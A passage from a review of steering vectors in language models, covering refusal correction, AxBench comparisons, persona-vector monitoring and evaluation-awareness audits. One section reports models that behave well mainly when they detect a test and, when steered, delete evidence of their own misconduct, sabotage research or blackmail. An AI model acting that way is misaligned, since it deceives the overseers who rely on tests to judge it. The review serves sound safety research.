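| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
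| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates and Llama close to its own. The improvement carried over to three adversarial methods not used in training, with success rates at most 2.5 percentage points above the unsteered rates. On written answers, the corrected vectors kept an average of 88% of the intended effect in Qwen 14B and slightly more than the original effect in the other two models. Refusals of borderline but harmless requests rose by at most about 4 percentage points compared with the original vector.

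The second and third aims were essential. When the researchers dropped both in a test on Llama, the learned direction made the model refuse almost indiscriminately, and false refusals rose by 50 points. The method is also much more complicated than taking a mean difference, because every vector needs its own training run and a collection of harmful prompts. It protects only refusal, so a corrected vector could still change any of the other behaviours in Ong and colleagues' matrix.

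### Vectors at right angles

When a researcher steers two behaviours at once, for example to get warmth without sycophancy, the two vectors may interfere with each other. One proposed remedy is to orthogonalise them, which means subtracting from one vector the part that points along the other. This is the same calculation as in the correction for refusal.

But vectors at right angles can still affect each other's behaviours, as in the example of thoroughness and uncertainty. Ong and colleagues cite *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) as finding that orthogonalising vectors doesn't eliminate the interference. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing the vectors for five personality traits to be strictly at right angles reduced their overlap but also made steering substantially less effective. Some traits, such as agreeableness and openness,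 share part of their representation, and orthogonalising their vectors removes the shared part.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) still recommends orthogonalising, but acknowledges that some interference remains. It attributes part of the problem to its contrast sets for warmth and sycophancy, which contained hardly any examples that were warm without being sycophantic, even though each set was meant to capture only one trait. If the examples never separate two traits, you can't tell from the vectors' geometry alone which part of their shared direction belongs to which trait. Writing more examples of honest warmth might help more than correcting the vectors afterwards.

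*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports a more positive result, independent control of all five personality traits. It trains the vectors one after another, with the shifts from earlier vectors already applied, so that each new vector accounts for them. The trained vectors ended up nearly at right angles to each other. However, they are probe directions, not mean differences, and the paper leaves tests on models with 70 billion or more parameters to future work.

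In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors that each steered a model well towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated task. This may be rarer with mean differences, which aren't trained, but it shows that testing each vector separately isn't enough to predict what their sum will do.

### Limiting the damage in advance

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a method meant to prevent side effects without listing them first. The paper defines collateral damage as the expected unintended shift towards directions other than the target. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two shifts of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. Ordinary steering in effect treats them as equally damaging. The method takes the difference into account when choosing the shift,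 much as FishBack does for next-token predictions.

In Qwen2.5-14B, average collateral damage had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy across six benchmarks. This supports using the measure to compare settings before running full tests. It is weaker evidence for the remedy, because stronger steering could increase collateral damage and lower accuracy without one causing the other.

Another approach is to steer only when needed. Siu and colleagues used a gate that applied the shift only when a prompt's activations were similar enough to a reference vector. For hallucination, this usually gave the strongest intended effect and added only minor side effects. It worked less well for bias, because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, so the gate opened too often. Prompts that open the gate still receive the full shift with all its side effects.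 Even with the gate in place, the hallucination vector made Llama-3.1-8B more willing to answer harmful requests.

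## When is it a better choice than prompting or fine-tuning?

Adding a vector is one of several ways to change what a model does. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, and fine-tuning can change far more than a single vector can. The practical differences are:

| | Prompting | Mean-difference vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text input | Activations | Weights, or a provider's training service |
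| Data needed | A description or a few examples | Two labelled groups, often about 100 texts each | Examples of the wanted output |
| Computation to prepare it | None | Forward passes | Forward and backward passes |
| Storage | A short text | Under 10 kB for a 7B model | About 50 MB for a small adapter |
| Cost while running | Extra tokens in every request | One addition per token | None once merged into the weights |
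| Adjustment | Rewording | Any strength, at any time | Another training run |

Cui and Chen, the source of the storage figures, report that their method took about 103 seconds on average for a set of 4,000 questions, compared with hours or days for reinforcement learning. Steering saves less time compared with training a small adapter (extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed) on a few hundred examples, which is much faster than reinforcement learning. Cui and Chen also point out that users can sometimes trick a model into revealing its prompt, but a steering vector never appears as text.

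A vector's small size also limits what it can do. If a layer computes $Wh + b$, shifting its input gives

$$W(h + \alpha v) + b = Wh + (b + \alpha Wv)$$

For that layer, steering is the same as changing only the constant $b$, while fine-tuning can also change $W$. Cui and Chen suggest that this limit may be why their vectors didn't reliably improve reasoning.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and a language model labels it based on the texts in which the feature is active. Adding a feature's direction to the activations also steers the model.

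For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training answers that expressed it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. The benchmark then tested two abilities. In the detection test, a method had to distinguish new texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. Some of the texts without the concept were deliberately confusing, for example by using a related word in another sense.

In the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while a method tried to bring the concept into the answers. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on the other five. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

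$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

The new method, ReFT-r1, trains one vector by gradient descent for both detection and steering. The vector's dot product with an activation detects the concept, and adding the vector makes the example answers more likely. The table gives averages over two layers in each model. The detection figures are the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

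| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit of activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small adapter) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

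The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting concepts, statistically tied with the probe and ReFT-r1. It steered better than SAE features but far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference but steered much worse, further evidence that the best direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled data also greatly improved detection but not steering.

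Prompting scored about 0.71 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger one, while steering with the mean difference scored 0.24 in both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but larger models generally follow instructions better, so the gap may be wider in today's models.

The detection scores may overstate how well the methods recognise meaning. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, probably because texts written by a language model to express a concept contain telltale words.

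### How far can one trust the ranking?

The benchmark puts the mean difference at a disadvantage because two of the four layers it tests are about three quarters of the way through the model, where steering tends to be weak. The mean difference averaged 0.17 at those layers and 0.31 at the two earlier ones. But ReFT-r1 scored 0.63 at the earlier layers, so the choice of layer explains only part of the gap between the two methods.

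The contrast sets weren't matched either. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the vector probably also contains the difference between the two models' writing styles. The instructions differed too. For a concept about code, the answers with the concept were all to coding instructions, while those without it were to a mixture of text, code and mathematics instructions. When Xenos and colleagues instead subtracted the average over many concepts, their mean-difference vectors scored 0.565 on ten AxBench concepts. That is more than twice the score here, although some of the increase may come from using different concepts.

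The mean difference beat the SAE feature on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels for SAE features often describe particular words rather than broader ideas, so a feature may do poorly because it was badly labeled.

The benchmark also tests only properties that are easy to request in a prompt, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering has a better chance of outperforming prompting when a model doesn't follow the request. When Chen and colleagues hid false claims in routine tasks, Qwen3.5-9B corrected far more of them with a mean-difference vector than with an instruction to check facts, but the vector also considerably reduced its general accuracy. For imitating public figures, however, Bas and Novak found that prompting worked much better than steering.

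### Using a vector on top of a prompt or fine-tuning

Prompting and steering can be combined. Cui and Chen gave each model ten worked examples of questions it had got wrong, then computed a vector from the mistakes it still made with those examples in the prompt. The vectors alone weren't consistently better than the examples alone, but adding a vector to the prompted model raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on bias, 2 to 4 on morality, and 16 to 18 on truthfulness and sycophancy. Inference-time intervention (ITI) added only about 2 points when Li and colleagues combined it with few-shot prompting.

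The same study compared steering with supervised fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, using Vicuna-7B and a version that someone else had fine-tuned on the benchmark. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy by 9 points and steering alone by 22. When both models were steered, their accuracy did not detectably differ. The comparison covers only one fine-tuned model, whose training Cui and Chen did not tune, and a better training run might have raised accuracy more.

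Their largest gains also came with side effects. When the search allowed strengths up to 32, vectors for sycophancy lowered accuracy on MMLU by an average of 21 points, and vectors for TruthfulQA lowered it by 13. Limiting the strength to 5 reduced the average loss to 9 points. Cui and Chen recommend a strength of about 1 and switching the vector off for other tasks. A user can do that between requests, whereas undoing fine-tuning means switching to another set of weights.

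### Monitoring character traits

A mean-difference vector can also be used for monitoring, because its dot product with an activation gives a score for the property, as with a linear probe. In AxBench, when about 1% of texts contained the concept, this method had an F1 score of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.44 to 0.50 for a language model asked to rate the text. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of real cases found. Part of this lead may come from the rating scale, because the language model could give only 0, 1 or 2, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold for an alarm.

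*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to character traits such as sycophancy. A language model turns a description of the trait into opposing instructions, for example to flatter the user or to be frank, and writes questions likely to bring the trait out. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is the mean activation for answers that show the trait minus the mean activation for answers that don't. Developers can track the model's activations along this vector during a conversation or over training, and subtract the vector from a finished model's activations to weaken the trait.

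Developers can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, to keep the model from learning that trait. Suppose the training examples would move the model's activations 3 units towards sycophancy. If the added vector already supplies those 3 units, training should change the weights little to produce that shift. Removing the vector after training should then leave the model about as sycophantic as it was before fine-tuning. A prompt used only after training can't prevent the model from learning the trait.

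Cui and Chen object that such methods still need a person or a strong language model to write and filter prompts for every trait. The prompts also don't adapt to the target model's particular mistakes.

Anthropic has used vectors for monitoring in its safety assessments. The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used emotion vectors and SAE features to study misaligned behaviour, but Peiris notes that it didn't report both for the episodes most relevant to alignment (*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, 2026). Without both, it is harder to tell whether an emotion vector responded to something like an emotion or to the kind of situation in the text.

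### Testing models that suspect a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Prompting is a poor remedy, because a sentence telling the model that the situation is real may itself look like part of a test. Fine-tuning to remove evaluation awareness would produce a different model from the one the developer plans to release. Steering can reduce it without changing the test or the model's weights.

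Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an audit of this kind. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness and steered against them one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". These four are mean-difference vectors only in a minimal sense, since each group contains one text.

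The main test had 100 scenarios in which the model could, for example, delete evidence of its misconduct. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against each of the 14 directions made it mention tests significantly less often. The misconduct rate stayed at zero with some directions, was 1 to 5% with most of the others, and reached 8 to 9% at its highest. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. Mentions of testing fell less, and misconduct stayed at zero.

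Steering had a weaker effect on other tests. Misconduct rose from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases) in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. A version of the model from partway through training misbehaved more when steered. Anthropic concludes that the final model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that training had also improved it in other ways.

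Anthropic also points out that no steered result on the main test exceeded the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of 11%. The comparison is imprecise, because nine cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The random features used as a control had the same length as the chosen SAE features, but the four prompt-pair vectors varied in length, so their effects lack an equally strong control. In one example, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

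### Did the vectors change awareness or something else?

Anthropic repeated the procedure with later models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later system card in which one vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, while random controls had much smaller effects.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) checked whether such vectors change a model's unstated awareness of being tested. They used vectors from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, computed from a control prompt and a matching prompt that said the model was being tested. They added these at every layer, usually at 10% of the average activation length in the middle layer. Another language model, trained to describe activations in words, then did so for 50 random tokens from each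 answer. The researchers counted an answer as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

Steering towards awareness raised the share of aware answers on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. This held even for exam questions where the model never mentioned a test. However, the descriptions came from activations to which the researchers had just added the vector, so the describing model may partly have detected the vector itself rather than a change in what Claude inferred about its situation.

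A replication raises a more serious doubt. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute applied Anthropic's approach to the open-weight model GLM-5 in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. A control vector made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to say that it was being tested and to refrain.

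The summary gives no exact rates, and the team still thought Anthropic's experiments probably reveal a real effect. But the finding shows why random directions may be too weak a control. Like any vector from a single pair, the awareness vector may have its effect because of accidental differences between the two texts, which a random direction doesn't reproduce. A stricter test would compare the awareness vector with dozens of vectors of the same length from unrelated sentence pairs. Averaging over many matched pairs about testing should also reduce the influence of these accidental differences.

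Researchers can avoid part of the problem by training a model to behave in a known way under test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector made it act during evaluation as it would in deployment. The researchers already knew how the model should behave in deployment, which nobody knows for a commercial model. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that using probes to steer several open models towards and away from test awareness had effects on safety that differed between models.

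Steering with a vector that represents being tested may also change a model's character. In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a model steered towards the idea of automated grading showed lower agreeableness and openness and gave more manipulative answers. If a vector used to suppress evaluation awareness has similar side effects, an auditor could mistake them for behaviour the model had been hiding.

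Audits of this kind will probably remain necessary. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this awareness had affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Steering as a hidden safeguard

Developers can also use steering to restrict a released model without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 would become less effective at helping develop frontier language models. The company named steering vectors, modified prompts and light fine-tuning as possible methods, and said that users wouldn't see these safeguards. Its other safeguards visibly switch the user to another model.

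According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed this decision within 48 hours after strong criticism, and such requests now also trigger a visible switch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the company revised its description of these safeguards two days after publication. A vector that leaves no trace in the text is useful in an audit, but it also prevents customers from telling whether a poor answer comes from the model's limits or a deliberate restriction.

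### Speech recognition

Many speech recognition models don't accept written instructions, so prompting is of little use for transcribing speech. In *How to Get the Best and Fairest Performance Out of Your ASR*, Herron, Colagrande and colleagues (2026) tried to make three such models more accurate for people whose speech the models transcribe poorly. They used two datasets, one of commands that 1,038 people gave to a smart speaker and one of speech from 24 non-native speakers of English.

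First they used mean differences. They averaged the activations for a standard group of speakers and for a target group, such as an age group or a dialect, and steered along the difference. Even with the best layer and strength chosen in hindsight, the average character error rate fell by no more than 0.07 percentage points. Then they trained a vector for every layer by gradient descent to reduce transcription errors, keeping the model's weights fixed. The table gives the error rates for the smart-speaker commands:

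| Model | No steering | Vectors trained on all kinds of speakers | Vectors trained on similar voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 7.82% | 5.75% | 5.39% |
| HuBERT | 5.84% | 4.14% | 3.50% |
| Whisper | 3.87% | 2.89% | 2.65% |

Most of the improvement came from adapting to the dataset as a whole. Grouping speakers into 100 clusters of similar voices, without using demographic labels, reduced errors further. Speakers with the highest error rates improved most, and the gaps between demographic groups narrowed in almost every comparison.

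The mean difference may have failed because of its contrast sets. Earlier work had succeeded with recordings of both groups saying the same sentences. Most speech collections lack such pairs, so Herron and colleagues let the sentences differ. The steering strength may also have been a cause. They scaled each difference to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 5 in all three models, although activations are much larger in some models than in others. The trained vectors had no fixed length and were applied to all layers at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

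### Matching the method to the task

Prompting is the best first choice when you can describe the behaviour in words and the model follows the description. It needs the least preparation, and it clearly performed best in AxBench. Worked examples in the prompt are also a strong alternative to a steering vector when labelled data is scarce.

Fine-tuning suits a permanent change, particularly one that requires new knowledge or skills, if the developer has good examples of the desired output. If the weights have to stay fixed but success can be measured clearly, for example by counting transcription errors, a trained vector will probably work better than a mean difference. The ReFT-r1 results and the speech experiment both suggest this.

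A mean-difference vector is most clearly the better choice when the model can already show the behaviour but instructions don't bring it out reliably, or when the instruction itself would spoil the result, as in a test of evaluation awareness. It also suits monitoring, and settings where users need to adjust the strength or switch the effect off between requests. In each case the researcher needs access to the activations, a well-matched contrast set and a test of side effects at the chosen strength. For an audit, they also need vectors built the same way from unrelated texts to serve as controls.

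## What does a successful shift show about how a model represents a concept?

Adding mean-difference vectors to a few attention heads made LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, calls steering a causality test for probes. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, whereas a vector that changes the output must affect something that later layers respond to. Concluding that the model stores truth in those attention heads, along the steering direction, also requires separate evidence that the heads and direction are special.

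### Would other heads have worked as well?

Research on editing facts had already raised this doubt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested a technique that makes GPT-J state a chosen falsehood by changing the weights of a single layer. The average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Since the edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

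In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch ran a similar test on inference-time intervention (ITI). They chose 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads by probe accuracy. Shifting these heads along their mean differences raised the true\*informative score far more than shifting 16 random heads did. They repeated the comparison with 16 random sets of heads, and shifting these often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

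This evidence for the location may be weaker than it looks, because the choice of heads and the vectors come from the same activations. If a probe can barely separate true from false answers in some head, the mean difference there may be mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have failed because their vectors were bad, not because they were the wrong heads.

To find out, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. They treated each question $x$ as a choice between a true answer $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$, and trained the edit to bring

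$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

close to a fixed target. Here $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\pi$ the edited model's. They tried targets from 1 to 5, which multiply the odds of the true answer against the false one by between 2.7 and about 150. The edit itself changes the attention step to

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\big(z_l^h + (a_l^\top z_l)\,b_l^h\big)$$

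where $z_l$ joins the outputs of all the heads in layer $l$, and training finds $a_l$ and $b_l^h$. The vector $b_l^h$ replaces ITI's mean difference, and $a_l^\top z_l$ replaces its fixed strength. Setting $b_l^h$ to zero for all other heads confines the edit to the chosen ones. The results were:

| Heads edited | Mean-difference shift | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| All | No better than the selected heads | Nearly perfect |
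| 16 selected by probes | Clear improvement | About as good as editing all heads |
| 16 random | Often no effect | Often as good as the selected heads |
| 1 random | Not tested | 5 of 24 as good as editing all heads |

Five of the 24 heads sampled were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the same share holds for the whole model, about 200 heads would each be enough, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from roughly 70 to 430. Location still matters, because the other 19 heads fell short. But when so many heads work, success at one of them can't show that the model stores truth there.

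The strength of a single-head edit can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer, because only $b_l^h$ is confined to one head. The training and test questions also came from TruthfulQA, where true answers are more often denials. A trained edit may therefore work partly by making the model more likely to deny things, and edits to many different heads might have that effect.

The heads with accurate probes kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch therefore suggest that the selected heads may matter more for the model's knowledge than for the text it generates, but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence either. Anyone monitoring truthfulness through a few heads would need to show that the model can't answer truthfully without them, or at least that other heads can't replace them.

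Information can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested factual recall by switching neurons off. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

### Different vectors with the same effect

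The direction may be no more unique than the location. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small shift $\alpha v$ changes the scores of the next tokens by approximately $\alpha Jv$, where $J$ is a matrix. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and $v + v_0$ steers exactly as well as $v$. Any multiple of $v_0$ works too, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. The argument has a gap, because $J$ differs between prompts and $v_0$ would have to have no effect on any of them.

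Their experiments used five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding random vectors at right angles to the mean difference changed the measured trait by about 0.12 standard deviations on average, which is unsurprising because random directions usually have little effect. They also compared the mean difference with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered texts differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. But two weak vectors would also produce similar texts, and Im and Li found that principal components steer poorly.

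In 2024, jacob g w reported finding several steering vectors that produced very similar behaviour although they were all at right angles to one another. A successful shift therefore can't establish that "the truth direction" exists, if that means the only direction that makes a model truthful.

### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's note of November 2026 describes the reverse case, a single vector with several unrelated effects. He tests two claims that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, used to make the linear representation hypothesis more precise:

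- **Composition as addition:** a model represents informal feedback by adding the vector for "feedback" to the vector for "informal writing style".
- **Intensity as scaling:** if a text probably refers to Monday but is ambiguous, the model adds a shorter vector in the Monday direction than it would for a clear reference.

In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to train one vector that steers a model towards four tasks, with only one task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. The training made the desired responses more likely while a KL divergence term limited other changes.

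This shouldn't be possible if both of Olah's claims hold for every direction. Suppose the vector is a sum of concept directions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ in certain proportions:

$$v = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + \dots$$

Tripling $v$ triples every coefficient, so it should produce a stronger version of the same mixture. It can't replace one task with another.

The two vectors mentioned earlier come from the second experiment. Their sum steers the model towards a task unrelated to either. By the same reasoning, the sum should contain both original mixtures, so this result contradicts the view that composition is addition.

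A nonlinear network can behave like this, as a small example shows. Let $r(a)$ be a neuron that outputs $a$ when $a$ is positive and zero otherwise, and combine three of them:

$$r(a-1) - 2\,r(a-2) + r(a-3)$$

The result is zero up to $a$ = 1, rises to 1 at $a$ = 2, then falls back to zero at $a$ = 3 and stays there. If $a$ is an activation's position along a steering vector, later layers with this kind of combination would respond to a medium shift but not to a small or large one. Other combinations could respond to other ranges.

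Hewitt's results are evidence against the intervention reading of the hypothesis, that adding a vector changes one concept and nothing else. They don't contradict the measurement reading, because a linear probe may still predict a concept accurately from activations. They are also compatible with the weak version, that a model represents some features as directions, as Hewitt acknowledges. He objects to relying on linearity without testing it, and the same caution applies to Belrose's guarantee, which assumes that the model reads the concept linearly.

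The results also show that a direction that steers a model doesn't necessarily represent a concept, even if the model represents every concept as a direction. Hewitt's vector steers towards negative sentiment at one strength, but it would be wrong to call it the model's direction for negative sentiment.

### Do trained vectors give a fair test?

No published rebuttal seems to have appeared in the few weeks since the note's release, but Hewitt anticipates the main objection, that his vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent may find a direction that produces the desired effect but that no ordinary text ever activates. A mean difference comes from activations on real texts, so it is more likely to reflect something the model represents without steering.

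Hewitt sees no reason to call mean differences more natural than trained vectors. He argues that averages of activations are also strange objects, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who considers the distinction important to define it formally, and accepts that a suitable definition may exist. Better steering doesn't settle whether trained vectors are equally natural, because the most effective way to change a model's output could be through a route the model never normally uses.

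Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives the objection some support. Shukla tested four steering methods on 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and compared the vectors with SAE features. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly at right angles to the features for their own concepts. Vectors computed without training seemed to match the features better, but the features they matched were mostly for formatting and syntax. For all methods and layers, the correct feature was among the 20 best matches at most 0.4% of the time. Inaccurate SAE labels, which are common, could also explain the poor matches.

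However, the model may process different steering vectors in much the same way, at least for refusal. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how refusal vectors affect later parts of the model. They found that different steering methods applied at the same layer relied on interchangeable circuits, the sets of components that pass the effect on to the output.

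Another argument for mean differences is that they often work on texts unlike those behind them. Marks and Tegmark's vectors, computed from statements about cities, changed how models labelled statements about Spanish words. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this more widely, with 12 tasks in six models. He subtracted the mean activation for prompts with incorrect worked examples from the mean for prompts with correct ones, then added the result to prompts with different wording. For antonyms, a vector might come from prompts like "The opposite of X is" and have to work on "antonym(X) =". The table gives accuracy for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

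| Task | Same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

The vectors capture more than the wording of a prompt, and Nadaf concludes that they work more like instructions than answers. When he applied the model's output vectors directly to the steering vectors to see which tokens they favoured, the top tokens were incoherent, even for vectors that gave over 90% accuracy. His conclusion is also consistent with where the vectors steered best, which was at layers 2 to 8, long before the correct answers became readable at layers 28 to 32.

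Jansma (2026) grants in *Truth is not a direction* that truth probes also generalise to some extent, but he adapts a classic argument from logic to argue that no probe can fully capture truth. Suppose a sentence states that a particular probe will label it false. If the probe labels it true, the sentence is false, and if the probe labels it false, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. This rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, but not one that is reliable about cities or vocabulary, which is all that most steering experiments need.

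Some researchers want to revise the hypothesis instead of abandoning it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) keeps a central axis for each concept but adds a plane at right angles to it, where some sectors are sensitive to steering and others aren't. This is meant to explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another, which a single direction for all prompts doesn't do.

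### Steering what a model says about itself

A vector can also pass a test of its meaning because the test is too narrow. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from risk. They measured behaviour with two games, in which the model chooses how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. Each card or pump brings more reward and more risk of loss. They measured self-report with a personality questionnaire and another about willingness to take risks.

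They built vectors in nine ways, mostly as mean differences, and grouped them by source. The table gives the median effect, measured in standard deviations of random vectors' effects. They counted effects above 3.5 as clear.

| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
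| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the two kinds of description clearly changed self-report in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. Raising the strength didn't help. Vectors from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but hardly affected self-report.

Only the instructions changed both, and their effect on behaviour depended heavily on words about quantity, such as "as many cards as possible". Removing 12 directions for such cues from the instruction vectors left 32% of that effect, compared with 74% for vectors from the model's own choices. The researchers acknowledge that the cues may be part of what the instruction means, since taking more risk in the card game involves turning over more cards.

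The directions for behaviour and self-report were nearly at right angles, and removing the part of a vector that overlapped with the other group left 92 to 102% of its effect. The behaviour vectors also don't seem to represent a general preference for risk, since those built from the model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a behaviour vector with a self-report vector. This moved behaviour and self-report in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk.

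A researcher who tested a "risk-taking" vector only with questionnaires would have concluded that it works, but been wrong about the model's choices. The study covers one trait and single decisions, so it doesn't show how often this happens with other traits or in longer tasks.

### Finding text that activates a vector

Researchers usually name a vector after the texts used to compute it, so a confound can go unnoticed. One way to check for this is to look for other texts whose activations point in the same direction. However, the best match in a collection of existing text may be weak or may match for an incidental reason.

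De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, instead train a copy of the model to write such text. The copy receives a vector $v$ and writes a text $x$. The original model then reads the text, and the copy's reward is the highest cosine similarity between $v$ and the activation $h_t$ of any token:

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

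Anyone with access to the original model can check the result with one forward pass. A description of the vector in words is harder to verify, because someone has to judge whether it is accurate.

They tested the method on Qwen3.6-27B with mean-difference vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench and trained vectors for 119 behaviours. A language model saw eight texts for each vector and had to pick the right concept or behaviour from ten options:

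| What the judge saw | Mean differences | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written to activate the vector | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Descriptions by a model trained to put activations into words | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Answers from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Best matches among 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Real texts about the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The high score for mean differences is good evidence that the vectors contain the intended concepts. It doesn't show that they contain nothing else, because the judge only had to pick the right concept out of ten. If a vector for cheerful reviews also contained a restaurant component, the judge could still pick "cheerful". Asking the judge to describe what the texts have in common, without giving it options, would be a better test for confounds.

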